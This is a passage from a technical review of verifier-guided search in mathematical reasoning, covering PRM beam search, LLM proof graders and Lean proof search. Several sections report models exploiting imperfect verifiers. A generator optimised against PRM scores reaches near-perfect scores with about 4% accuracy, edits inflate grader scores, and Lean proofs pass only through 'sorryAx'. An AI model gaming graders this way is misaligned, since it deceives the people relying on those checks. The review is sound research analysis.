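The generator completed every candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and a candidate counted as valid if any completion reached the right answer. An unsolved problem counted as a generation failure if some round had no valid candidates, and as a selection failure if a round had valid candidates but the search kept none of them.

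Selection accounted for 77.1% (Mistral on MATH) to 88.6% (DeepSeekMath on GSM8K) of failures, and for 81–84% on the unfamiliar levels. The tracing was not repeated for the PRM.

The method probably overstates the verifier's share, because a bad candidate can count as valid through luck. Suppose all 64 candidates in a round are equally weak, and each completion has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer. With 16 completions per candidate, at least one of the 64 is almost certain to count as valid. But the eight candidates the search keeps have only 128 completions in total, and there is a 28% chance that all of them fail. When that happens, the method records a selection failure, even though no verifier could have chosen better.

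In a separate test, Yu and colleagues ran the OVM and the PRM on the first step only, with up to 256 candidates. They compared each verifier with an ideal selector that always keeps a valid candidate if there is one. As the pool grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate. The verifiers' success at keeping one rose slightly, levelled off or fell, depending on the setting. Lucky labels could explain the levelling off, since the ideal selector benefits from every extra candidate while the number kept stays the same, but they don't explain a fall.

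Keeping more candidates narrowed the gap, but it remained large even with 16. In the full searches, selection failures were also most common in rounds where few candidates were valid. That fits the false-positive ceiling, which is lowest when correct solutions are rare. This is a problem for beam search, whose main purpose is to find solutions that independent sampling would rarely produce.

### Coverage is not accuracy

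With one path, coverage equals accuracy, so a user would see the one-path gains in the table. With 32 paths, coverage can exceed accuracy, because it gives full credit even if 31 of the solutions are wrong, while a user without an answer key has to pick one.

Suppose each independent sample has a 10% chance of being correct on each of 100 problems. With 32 samples per problem, about 97 problems get at least one correct solution, but a solution picked at random is correct on only about 10. Now suppose beam search returns 32 correct solutions on 50 of the problems and 32 wrong ones on the other 50. Its coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, is 47 points lower, but a random pick is correct on 50 problems.

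So Yu and colleagues' results are most relevant to settings with an exact final check, such as computer-checked proof, where any correct solution in the pool can be identified. For someone who has only the PRM, accuracy could fall by much less than the 38-point drop in coverage, or even rise.

The example is extreme, but beams do tend to become uniform. With eight continuations per path, one partial solution has 64 possible descendants after two rounds, so a single first step can fill a beam of 32 by then. Yu and colleagues' search gave priority to non-duplicate steps, but that doesn't exclude a reworded copy or a second version of the same bad idea.

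Joo and Klabjan explain that this is worse than random error because a PRM tends to make similar errors on similar text. Sixteen surviving paths may therefore all contain the same mistake in different words.

Widening the beam does not reliably make up for a verifier's errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an artificial example in which the beam width needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution. By the halfway point of an H-step solution, any beam of up to 2^(H/2 − 1) paths has discarded every path that began with one particular first choice. For a 20-step solution, this happens with any beam of up to 512 paths.

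### Accuracy when the PRM picks the answer

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared search methods by the accuracy of the selected answers, using a PaLM 2 model from Google on MATH. They trained their PRM on rollouts and also used it to select the final answer. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often ended up less accurate than best-of-n. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same budget.

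The questions were sorted into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. In the hardest group, no method helped much.

This result is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that beam search lost most on hard problems, though it seems to be the reverse. On an easy question most samples are correct, so best-of-n rarely goes wrong, and beam search has little to improve and can introduce the PRM's mistakes. On a hard question correct samples are rare. Under coverage, one correct sample is enough for repeated sampling to solve the question, but a PRM will often fail to pick that sample out of a large pool. Beam search can help there by making correct solutions a larger share of the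 pool, even if it leaves more questions without any correct solution than repeated sampling does.

Later experiments with newer models had mixed results. Joo and Klabjan (2026) tested two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. The next table shows the accuracy of PRM-guided beam search minus that of best-of-n, in percentage points. AIME is a difficult American competition for high-school students.

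| Generator and budget | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −7.8 | −2.3 |
| Qwen, 64 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Phi, 16 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| Phi, 64 | +1.8 | +0.6 | +2.2 | +3.4 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, beam search did better relative to best-of-n at 64 than at 16, the opposite of the trend Snell and colleagues reported.

 

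This is weak evidence, however. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so even with three runs, one extra correct answer in one run changes the average by 1.1 points. Most of the other differences are small too.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, testing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math generator and the PRM made for it on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy, beam search with four paths and six continuations per path averaged about 72%, and Monte Carlo tree search averaged 71.2%. Neither tree search differed from best-of-8 by a statistically significant amount, but both generated considerably more text.

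Choosing from more continuations at each step didn't help either. Keeping the best of 20 gave 71.2%, against 71.6% for the best of 6. The worst method, at 46%, always extended the highest-scoring unfinished solution in the tree and stopped at the first complete solution.

At least one of eight samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so a perfect selector would have scored 7 points higher than best-of-8. Cinquin and colleagues blame how the PRM scores early steps. A step's score correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

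Even a perfect PRM's scores would correlate less with the final outcome early in a solution, because the outcome is still uncertain. The drop in correlation is therefore weaker evidence against the PRM than it seems. It still makes beam search less reliable, because beam search has to prune partial solutions using those early scores.

Search results depend heavily on the quality of the PRM. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested several PRMs with budgets of 4 to 256 solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, search guided by Math-Shepherd's PRM did worse on MATH-500 than a plain majority vote. With the newer Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs, accuracy rose substantially as the budget grew, and search usually beat best-of-n. PRMs that were better at detecting errors also tended to give better search results.

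This is a good reason not to treat Yu and colleagues' PRM results as typical, since their PRMs were trained on the Math-Shepherd data. It doesn't overturn their finding about coverage, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

### Which errors get selected

Snell and colleagues found two recurring faults in solutions that their searches had favoured. Some ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long. They had also tried a PRM trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but it was easy to exploit even with best-of-n. They suspected a mismatch between the labelled solutions, which GPT-4 had written, and those in the search, which PaLM 2 wrote.

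Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with length. One PRM gave high scores to short solutions with wrong answers. Searches guided by a related PRM produced nearly twice as much text with the same generator and budget. The training solutions averaged 237 tokens (word fragments) for the first PRM and 333 for the second, so the first PRM's bias toward short solutions may come from its training data.

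They also compared ways of choosing the final answer. With Skywork's 7B PRM, taking the single top-scored solution gave 83.0–85.8% on MATH-500, depending on how they combined the step scores, against 86.8% for a majority vote. With Qwen's 7B PRM, the choice made almost no difference. Skywork's highest scores were therefore less reliable than its scores in general, which hurts best-of-n because it selects the top-scored solution.

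In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) edited solutions and their questions to test which changes affect these two PRMs' scores. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen PRM (7B) | Skywork PRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
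| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an invented assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Both PRMs correctly ignored changes of wording. But a solution to a completely different question lost only a fifth to a third of a point on average. The paper is inconsistent about which PRM handled this worse. According to its text, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's hardly moved, which doesn't match the averages. Either way, at least one PRM gave high scores to many solutions that answered the wrong question.

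With the invented assumptions added, Qwen's PRM cut some scores almost to zero and left many others nearly unchanged, while Skywork's PRM usually changed its scores only slightly. A small penalty isn't always a mistake, because some of these additions are fairly harmless, such as assuming that two numbers exceed 20 and then carrying on as before.

A generator is unlikely to answer an unrelated question, but it may well misread a number and then reason correctly from the wrong value. The test with changed numbers is closest to that error, and Qwen's PRM did well on it. With Skywork's PRM, a search could much more easily select a fluent solution to a misread problem.

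When Tiwari and colleagues trained a small generator to maximise PRM scores on AIME problems, the scores rose above 0.8 with one PRM and to 1.0 with another, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. Search puts less optimisation pressure on the PRM, because it can only choose among solutions that a fixed generator writes.

The rule for combining step scores can also make a verifier easier or harder to exploit. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for edits that made a correct GSM8K solution wrong but raised its score from Qwen's 7B PRM. They found 44 when the solution's score was the average of its step scores and only one when it was the minimum. An average allows high scores on other steps to make up for one bad step. On MATH-500, they found 41 such edits with the average and 19 with the minimum, although the score gains under the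 minimum were tiny.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All the accuracy and coverage figures above come from comparing final answers with a key, so the careless solution to 3(x + 2) = x + 10 would count as correct. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read the solutions to find out how much this matters as search grows.

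The readers checked solutions to 90 AIME problems, 100 problems from MATH-500 and 100 from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. They looked for calculation errors, misunderstood concepts, faulty logic and missing steps, but ignored minor slips. The solutions came from best-of-n, a score-weighted vote, tree search and a form of beam search that divides the beam into independent parts for diversity.

Accuracy rose with n under both answer-key and reader grading. The gap between the two grades remained at every n and for every method. More search therefore produced more solutions with correct reasoning, but it did not eliminate flawed solutions with right answers.

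Among solutions that reached the right answer, the share with flawed reasoning was larger on harder problems. It was also larger for general-purpose Llama models than for Qwen's mathematics models. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate on AIME than Llama-3.1-70B. Much of that difference arose because Llama often gave an answer without showing the work. The rates therefore include solutions with missing steps as well as those with wrong ones.

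Coverage fell the most when the readers graded solutions instead of the answer key. On AIME, coverage was far above best-of-n accuracy under the key, but the gap was much smaller when the readers graded both. This makes sense because coverage needs only one lucky answer among many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses per problem would include the correct answer for about 23% of the problems.

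Yu and colleagues graded by final answer alone, and 32 independent attempts offer more chances for a lucky answer than 32 similar ones. Some of repeated sampling's lead over beam search in their experiments may therefore be due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of a 40-point gap, but the true gap is probably smaller.

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two large open models to find the flawed solutions, and all three did poorly, so another language model cannot easily replace human readers.

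### Stronger generators

The 7B results may not carry over to current models. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 generators from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that search beat best-of-n for small models but lost to it for large ones. At 72 billion parameters, best-of-n won at every difficulty level. A strong generator gets most steps right without help, so step-by-step selection has fewer errors to remove and can still introduce its own.

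The total benefit is also smaller for larger models. With the best method for each model, Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 31.6% to 76.4% on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-72B rose from 83.8% to 91.8%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 97.3% without external search, which leaves almost no room for a PRM to help or harm results on this benchmark.

Reasoning models also produce long solutions in which they check and revise earlier steps, so an early mistake less often leads to a wrong answer. A PRM that correctly marks such a step as wrong could lead beam search to discard a solution that the model would have corrected. The 7B generators in Yu and colleagues' study were trained on short worked solutions, which rarely include such corrections.

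External selection can still help these models on harder problems. Liu and colleagues' best method raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's solutions, from 63.3% to 83.3% on AIME 2024, a gain of six problems out of 30. On problems hard enough for the strongest current models, correct continuations become rare again, and Yu and colleagues' verifiers failed most often under that condition. None of these experiments tested a 2026 frontier model on such problems.

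## Natural-language proofs graded by a model

The PRMs in the beam-search experiments were fairly small models, and most were trained on automatically generated labels. Olympiad proofs are harder to judge, because many have no final answer to check against a key. But developers have put far more work into the graders for these proofs than into those PRMs, which makes the proofs a good test of whether an informal verifier stays reliable under heavy search.

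The main example is DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and grades them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained it.

### Training the grader

An earlier model wrote proofs for 17,503 contest problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0.

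The grader sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It works through the key steps, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for matching the mathematicians. If they gave the proof s and the grader gives s′, the reward is

$$R = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The grader can receive the full reward for giving a bad proof the right low score, even if the fault it cites doesn't exist.

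To close the loophole, mathematicians also scored the grader's written analyses, and DeepSeek trained a second grader on those scores. The second grader checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the proof's score. DeepSeek then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so that the first grader was no longer rewarded for inventing faults. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader scored proofs as accurately as before. However, those ratings came from the second grader, and the first grader had been trained to raise them.

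Having a second grader check the faults reported by the first mainly prevents false alarms. If the first grader misses an error, the second has no reported fault to check.

DeepSeek next trained the proof generator, using the grader's score as part of the reward. The generator also had to assess its own proof, and the accuracy of that assessment made up 24% of the reward. Without such training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws.

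As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and the grader needed new training examples. DeepSeek automated the labelling by grading each new proof many times and having the second grader vote on whether the reported faults were real. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported fault held up, it got a 1. In the last two training rounds this process entirely replaced human labelling, and DeepSeek's checks found that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every grading misses an error, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as correct, and the next grader learns to accept that error.

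### Half a million gradings

For the hardest problems, the search starts with 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 gradings. It then pairs each of the 64 proofs with the highest average scores with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report faults. The generator writes a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 of its gradings, or after 16 rounds. If every revision also gets 64 gradings, a search that runs all 16 rounds produces about 8,000 proofs and half a million gradings per problem.

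Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score that year was 90.

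All 20 fully solved problems had a proof that passed all 64 gradings. On the other four, the model typically identified real faults in its own proofs. These results are encouraging, but 20 correct acceptances are a small sample. If 14% of accepted proofs were wrong, 20 correct ones in a row would still occur about one time in twenty.

Shao and colleagues also had experts mark the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind. The model beat DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half. DeepSeek's own grader marked the proofs in two other tests. On 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist, for example, proof scores rose as the model got more chances to revise, up to eight attempts in all. Scores from that grader would rise whether the proofs were getting better or only getting better at passing the grader.

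### Random errors and shared errors

If a single grading passes a particular wrong proof with probability q, then m independent gradings all pass it with probability q^m. With q = 20% and m = 64, that is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so requiring all 64 gradings to pass seems enough to reject the proof.

But q varies between proofs. Suppose 99% of wrong proofs have an ordinary flaw that each grading has a 20% chance of missing, and the other 1% have a flaw that the grader always misses, such as a plausible misuse of a theorem.

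| Gradings that must all pass | Proofs with an ordinary flaw accepted | Proofs with an unrecognised flaw accepted | All wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 100% | 1.2% |
| 16 | almost 0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 64 | almost 0% | 100% | 1.0% |

The first few gradings remove nearly all the random grading errors, and further gradings change almost nothing. Out of 8,000 wrong proofs, about 80 would pass any number of gradings. Revision can make this worse, because the critiques lead the generator to repair only the flaws that the grader can detect.

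Some flaws fall between these extremes. If each grading misses a flaw 95% of the time, the flaw survives 16 gradings in 44% of cases but 64 gradings in only 4%, so a large panel can still be worth the extra compute. But a large panel also rejects many good proofs. If each grading wrongly faults a correct proof 2% of the time, that proof passes all 64 only 27% of the time.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured how little repetition helps against a shared error. They planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and had experts grade them from 0 to 7. Models graded the same solutions using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows how far above or below the experts' grades the models' grades were on average.

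| Grader | One grading | Majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.24 | +2.15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | +1.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.35 | +1.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 |

The sampling settings allowed little variation between gradings, so this test probably understates how much voting can reduce random errors. Still, three of the four models clearly graded too generously, and voting did not correct this.

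Combining graders works better if they make different mistakes. The Nemotron system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* follows DeepSeek's search design but uses several versions of one model. In an audit of 300 proofs, the strictest version accepted eight wrong proofs even when a proof had to pass all eight of its gradings. A second strict version rejected six of those eight proofs, and a more lenient version rejected only two.

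The two strict versions together accepted 25 proofs, two of which were wrong. One had only a minor formal slip. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. The lenient version also gave this proof full marks, so it passed all 24 gradings. A jury of models from three other companies decided which proofs were correct, so the audit would miss any mistake that the jury and the graders both made.

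### How often graders accept wrong proofs

The most detailed measurements come from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which uses 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier wrong step.

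| Grader | Wrong steps accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 9% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 20% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 41% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78% | 22% | 44% |

Graders do better on whole solutions because they can reject a flawed solution by faulting any one step, even if that step is correct. The last row shows the PRM that did best in the comparison by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. On these proofs, it accepted most wrong steps and rejected nearly half of the correct solutions.

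Pandit and colleagues also had a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, quickly grade each proof up to 16 times and took the majority vote, but found no real gain. Letting the model reason longer in a single grading helped considerably.

Even with GPT-5's false-positive rate of 6%, most of the proofs it accepts can be wrong when correct proofs are rare. At its error rates, about 85% of accepted proofs are correct if 30% of the candidates are correct, but only about 12% if 1% are.

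In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard USAMO problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither a majority vote of five gradings nor a reference solution fixed this.

Mahdavi and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on human-labelled proofs made a smaller model much better at judging proofs. But on problems with numerical answers, the solutions it accepted were hardly more likely to have the right answer than those it accepted before training. They suspect that it had mostly learned to notice poor presentation, such as missing justifications. A search against such a grader would tend to select well-presented proofs, whether or not the mathematics was right.

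*LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from research mathematics. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted and confirmed 67–83% of them, depending on the model. These proofs came from a single attempt per lemma, without search.

Most of these graders date from 2025, and they don't include DeepSeek's specially trained grader. Newer graders are probably better, but Gemini 3 Pro's generous marks in the test by Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the problem remains.

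### More candidates, with people grading the winner

The most direct test of search is to increase the number of candidate proofs and have people grade the one the model selects. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, using 16 proofs by OpenAI's o3 for each of 29 problems. Experts scored all 464 proofs from 0 to 7.

With 16 candidates, the best grader selected proofs that averaged 4.14, compared with 4.62 for perfect selection. Its average stayed close to that of perfect selection as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 16. A grader that only labeled proofs "correct" or "incorrect" selected proofs that averaged 2.48, partly because it could not rank the proofs it accepted. Some methods that compared proofs in pairs got worse with more candidates.

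The best grader, however, took the median of five gradings and had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, o3 scored weak proofs 1.7 points higher on average and was notably worse at selecting proofs. Open problems have no reference solution, and DeepSeek's grader also has to work without one.

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used larger pools, with 48 candidate proofs labelled by people for each of 18 problems. Its trained 8-billion-parameter grader selected better proofs than the model it was trained from. In a separate test, the same grader accepted about 43% of wrong proofs, so success at ranking a few dozen candidates does not guarantee a low false-acceptance rate.

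The Nemotron developers also tested larger pools, with the jury of models grading the proofs. Doubling the first-round attempts by one version of the model from 128 to 256 raised the total score of the selected proofs from 135 to 139 out of 210. The gain is small, but there is no sign of the decline that exploitation would cause.

Human graders gave that system's IMO 2026 proofs 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It got full marks on the four problems where the panel had accepted a proof, and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, where the panel had accepted none. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* says the models had a "shared blind spot" on those two problems, because both the panel and the jury rated the proofs too highly. But the overestimate across both problems was only about two points out of 14, and the panel still rejected both proofs. The refuted proof from the audit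 is much better evidence of a blind spot.

The developers let the search on Problem 6 continue after the contest. After more than eight hours, it found a proof that the panel rated more highly, and independent mathematicians unofficially gave it 4 points out of 7. In this case, the grader's higher rating corresponded to a better proof.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a similar result for another system that repeatedly solves and grades. Experts who marked its final proofs blind agreed closely with a separate automatic grader. This suggests that the search was not selecting proofs that fool models in general, since the automatic grader should then have given clearly higher marks than the experts.

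### A robust grader or a strong generator?

DeepSeek's contest results show that its generator and grader work well together, but not that the grader is robust. A mediocre grader could give the same results if the generator often writes correct proofs.

The Nemotron results suggest that a strong generator and repeated grading and revision both matter. Three of its four full-mark IMO proofs came from the first round, before any revision. But on its 30 development problems, the number with an accepted proof rose from 13 after the first round to 25 by the end, and the jury gave 23 of those 25 proofs full marks, so grading and revision clearly helped there. The most likely explanation for both systems is that the grader is good but consistently misses a few kinds of error, and the generator is strong enough that the search usually finds a correct proof before it finds a flawed one the grader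 would accept.

For DeepSeek, it would help to know how often human markers would accept a random proof from the first 64. Choosing a correct proof would be strong evidence that the grader works if the rate were 2%, but much weaker evidence if it were 80%, because random selection would then also do well on most problems.

A fuller experiment would keep the generator fixed and use problems that it rarely solves. Experts would mark the selected proof and a random proof from pools of 1, 16, 256 and 4,096 candidates, without knowing which was which. If the selected proofs kept improving as the pools grew while the random ones stayed poor, the improvement would come from the grader's selection. If the selected proofs improved and then got worse, the search would be exploiting the grader's errors. Developers could also give the system subtly false statements to prove. Every accepted proof would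 be a false positive, so they could count errors over thousands of candidates without experts reading the proofs.

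## Proof search scored by the Lean proof checker

A generator can also write its proof in a formal language, so that a program decides whether the proof is valid. Most recent work of this kind uses Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant. The starting point is a *formal statement* of the theorem. The equation 3(x + 2) = x + 10 could become:

```
theorem solve (x : ℝ) (h : 3 * (x + 2) = x + 10) : x = 2 := by
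```

Here x is a real number, h is the assumption that the equation holds, and x = 2 is the claim. The proof follows the word `by` and is usually a list of *tactics*, commands that each carry out one step. After each tactic, Lean shows the *proof state*, the facts available so far and the goals left to prove. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

This table shows the results of different first tactics. The `have` tactic adds a new fact, and `linarith` tries to prove the goal by linear arithmetic.

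| First tactic | Lean's response | Proof state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `have h1 : 3*x + 6 = x + 10 := by linarith` | accepts | one more fact, same goal |
| `have h1 : 3*x + 2 = x + 10 := by linarith` | error | unchanged |
| `have h1 : 3*x + 7 = x + 11 := by linarith` | accepts | one more fact, same goal |
| `exfalso` | accepts | the goal is now to prove a contradiction |
| `linarith` | accepts | no goals left |

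Lean catches the forgotten multiplication in 3x + 2 = x + 10 but, like the line-by-line algebra checker, accepts the useless 3x + 7 = x + 11. The tactic `exfalso` is worse because it makes this proof impossible to finish. It changes the goal to proving a contradiction, which is sensible when the assumptions conflict, but these don't, since x = 2 satisfies the equation. Lean still accepts the step because it checks only whether a step is legal.

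Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, so a small program called the *kernel* checks the fully detailed proof they build. A theorem that passes this check is proved unless the kernel has a bug or the formal statement is wrong.

Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of any part of a proof they want to leave for later. Lean then accepts the file but warns that the theorem uses `sorry`. `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which, according to Lean's reference manual, can prove anything and should not appear in a finished proof.

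Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used `sorry` to break up hard problems. A general-purpose model sketched each proof as a series of intermediate claims, with `sorry` in place of each claim's proof, and a smaller model then tried to prove the claims one by one. Lean can check that such a sketch is well formed, but its verdict is the same whether the claims are easy to prove, very hard to prove or false.

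### Searching with Lean as the final check

In the simplest search, the generator writes many complete proofs without guidance, and Lean checks which are valid. Ren and colleagues tested their largest model, which has 671 billion parameters, this way on the miniF2F test set of 244 formalised problems from school mathematics and competitions. It solved 61.9% with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 and 88.9% with 8,192. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 attempts added only 2.3 percentage points.

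In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tried to get better results from a fixed number of attempts by adding a guide. Their method is a Monte Carlo tree search over proof plans, in which one model is normally used for three roles.

As the *decomposer*, the model proposes the next step of the plan in one English sentence, such as a suggestion to use induction on n. It makes four proposals each time the search expands a branch. As the *critic*, it rates each proposal from 0 to 100 for how much it simplifies the problem, how well it fits the earlier steps, how directly it translates into Lean and whether it avoids repetition. As the *generator*, it writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan so far, and Lean checks them. The reward for a proposal is

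$$r = \frac{\text{average of five critic ratings}}{100} + \frac{\text{proofs that Lean accepts}}{\text{proofs written}}$$

If a proposal has an average rating of 70 and Lean accepts one of two proofs for it, it scores 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. The second term is essentially *Math-Shepherd*'s soft rollout label, with Lean in place of the answer key. Lean never checks the plan itself, because the plan is in English.

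The search expands four branches with four proposals each, for a total of 16 plans. The budget is 16 attempts with one proof per plan and 256 with 16 proofs per plan. The next table shows the percentage of miniF2F problems solved, averaged over five runs, with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the small version of Ren and colleagues' model.

| Attempts | Complete proofs without a guide | Tree search, critic only | Tree search, critic and Lean |
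|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 77.1 |
| 64 | 76.3 | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| 128 | 77.5 | not tested | 81.4 |
| 256 | 78.2 | not tested | 82.6 |

Tree search with both rewards consistently outperformed unguided sampling. At 32 attempts, it also used about a third less text, because the generator wrote shorter answers when it had a plan.

The 5-point gap between the last two columns at 64 attempts probably comes from some other difference between the two set-ups, not from Lean's verdicts improving the guide. Lean's part of the reward stays at zero until Lean accepts a proof, and by then the problem is solved. Before that point, both versions of the search follow the critic alone, so they should solve equally many problems if they send equally many proofs to Lean.

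A second test suggests that the guide may matter less than the plans. Vamshi and Yang divided 32 attempts in several ways, using another Lean prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B. Sixteen separate one-step plans solved 82.1% of the problems, and the standard four-by-four search solved 84.2%. A single plan extended one step at a time, sixteen times, solved 84.3%. This last search did as well as the standard one even though it had only one branch, so neither the critic nor Lean could influence it.

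The choice of critic still affected the success rate. In the standard search, it was 84.2% with Goedel's model as the critic, 86.1% with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and 82.7% with Kimina-Prover-7B.

### Learned judges of Lean proofs

Being able to write Lean proofs does not make a model good at judging them. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, tested this with 250 pairs of proofs for miniF2F problems, one correct and one wrong in each pair. They used five kinds of wrong proof, with 50 pairs for each:

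- a correct proof with one small change, such as a swapped assumption
- a failed proof with comments that defend its reasoning
- Python code where there should be a Lean proof
- a proof with a mistake that Lean provers often make
- a long, sophisticated-looking proof that doesn't work

The models either scored the two proofs separately or compared them directly.

| Judge | Correct proof scored higher | Correct proof preferred in direct comparison |
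|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 36.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 13.7% | 9.4% |

In the direct comparison, a model had to pick the correct proof in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. When it scored the two proofs separately, a tie counted as a failure. The provers' very low results therefore probably reflect ties and a bias towards one position more than a preference for wrong proofs. Ulusan and colleagues point out that these models were trained to write proofs, but not to find errors in them.

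Claude Opus 4.5 also generated the errors for the benchmark, which could have helped or hurt its score. Newer models would probably do better. Still, a judge that so often prefers the wrong proof or can't decide would be a poor substitute for Lean as the final check.

The benchmark is much weaker evidence of how well a model guides search. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B ranks near the bottom of the table, yet it was the most useful critic in Vamshi and Yang's search. A guide has to rate unfinished plans, while the benchmark contains finished proofs, which Lean can check by itself.

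### Proofs that compiled but proved nothing

Lean's kernel comes close to the perfect accuracy that Ulusan and colleagues attribute to Lean's verdicts. But a search also relies on other software to run Lean and interpret its output, and that software can introduce mistakes.

Vamshi and Yang found such mistakes when they ran their search on PutnamBench, a harder set of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They audited every proof that compiled, meaning Lean processed it without reporting an error. Many of the proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B depended on `sorryAx`, so part of the argument was missing. This table shows how many of the 659 problems the model appeared to solve and how many of those solutions passed the audit.

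| Method | Attempts | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs without a guide | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Complete proofs without a guide | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Using the same tree search, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 26 problems with 32 attempts and 36 with 128. DeepSeek's prover scored higher than Goedel-Prover before the audit and far lower after it.

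The extra attempts also look less valuable when only valid solutions are counted. For unguided sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts added five apparent solutions but only one valid one. For tree search, the same increase added 17 apparent solutions, of which nine were valid.

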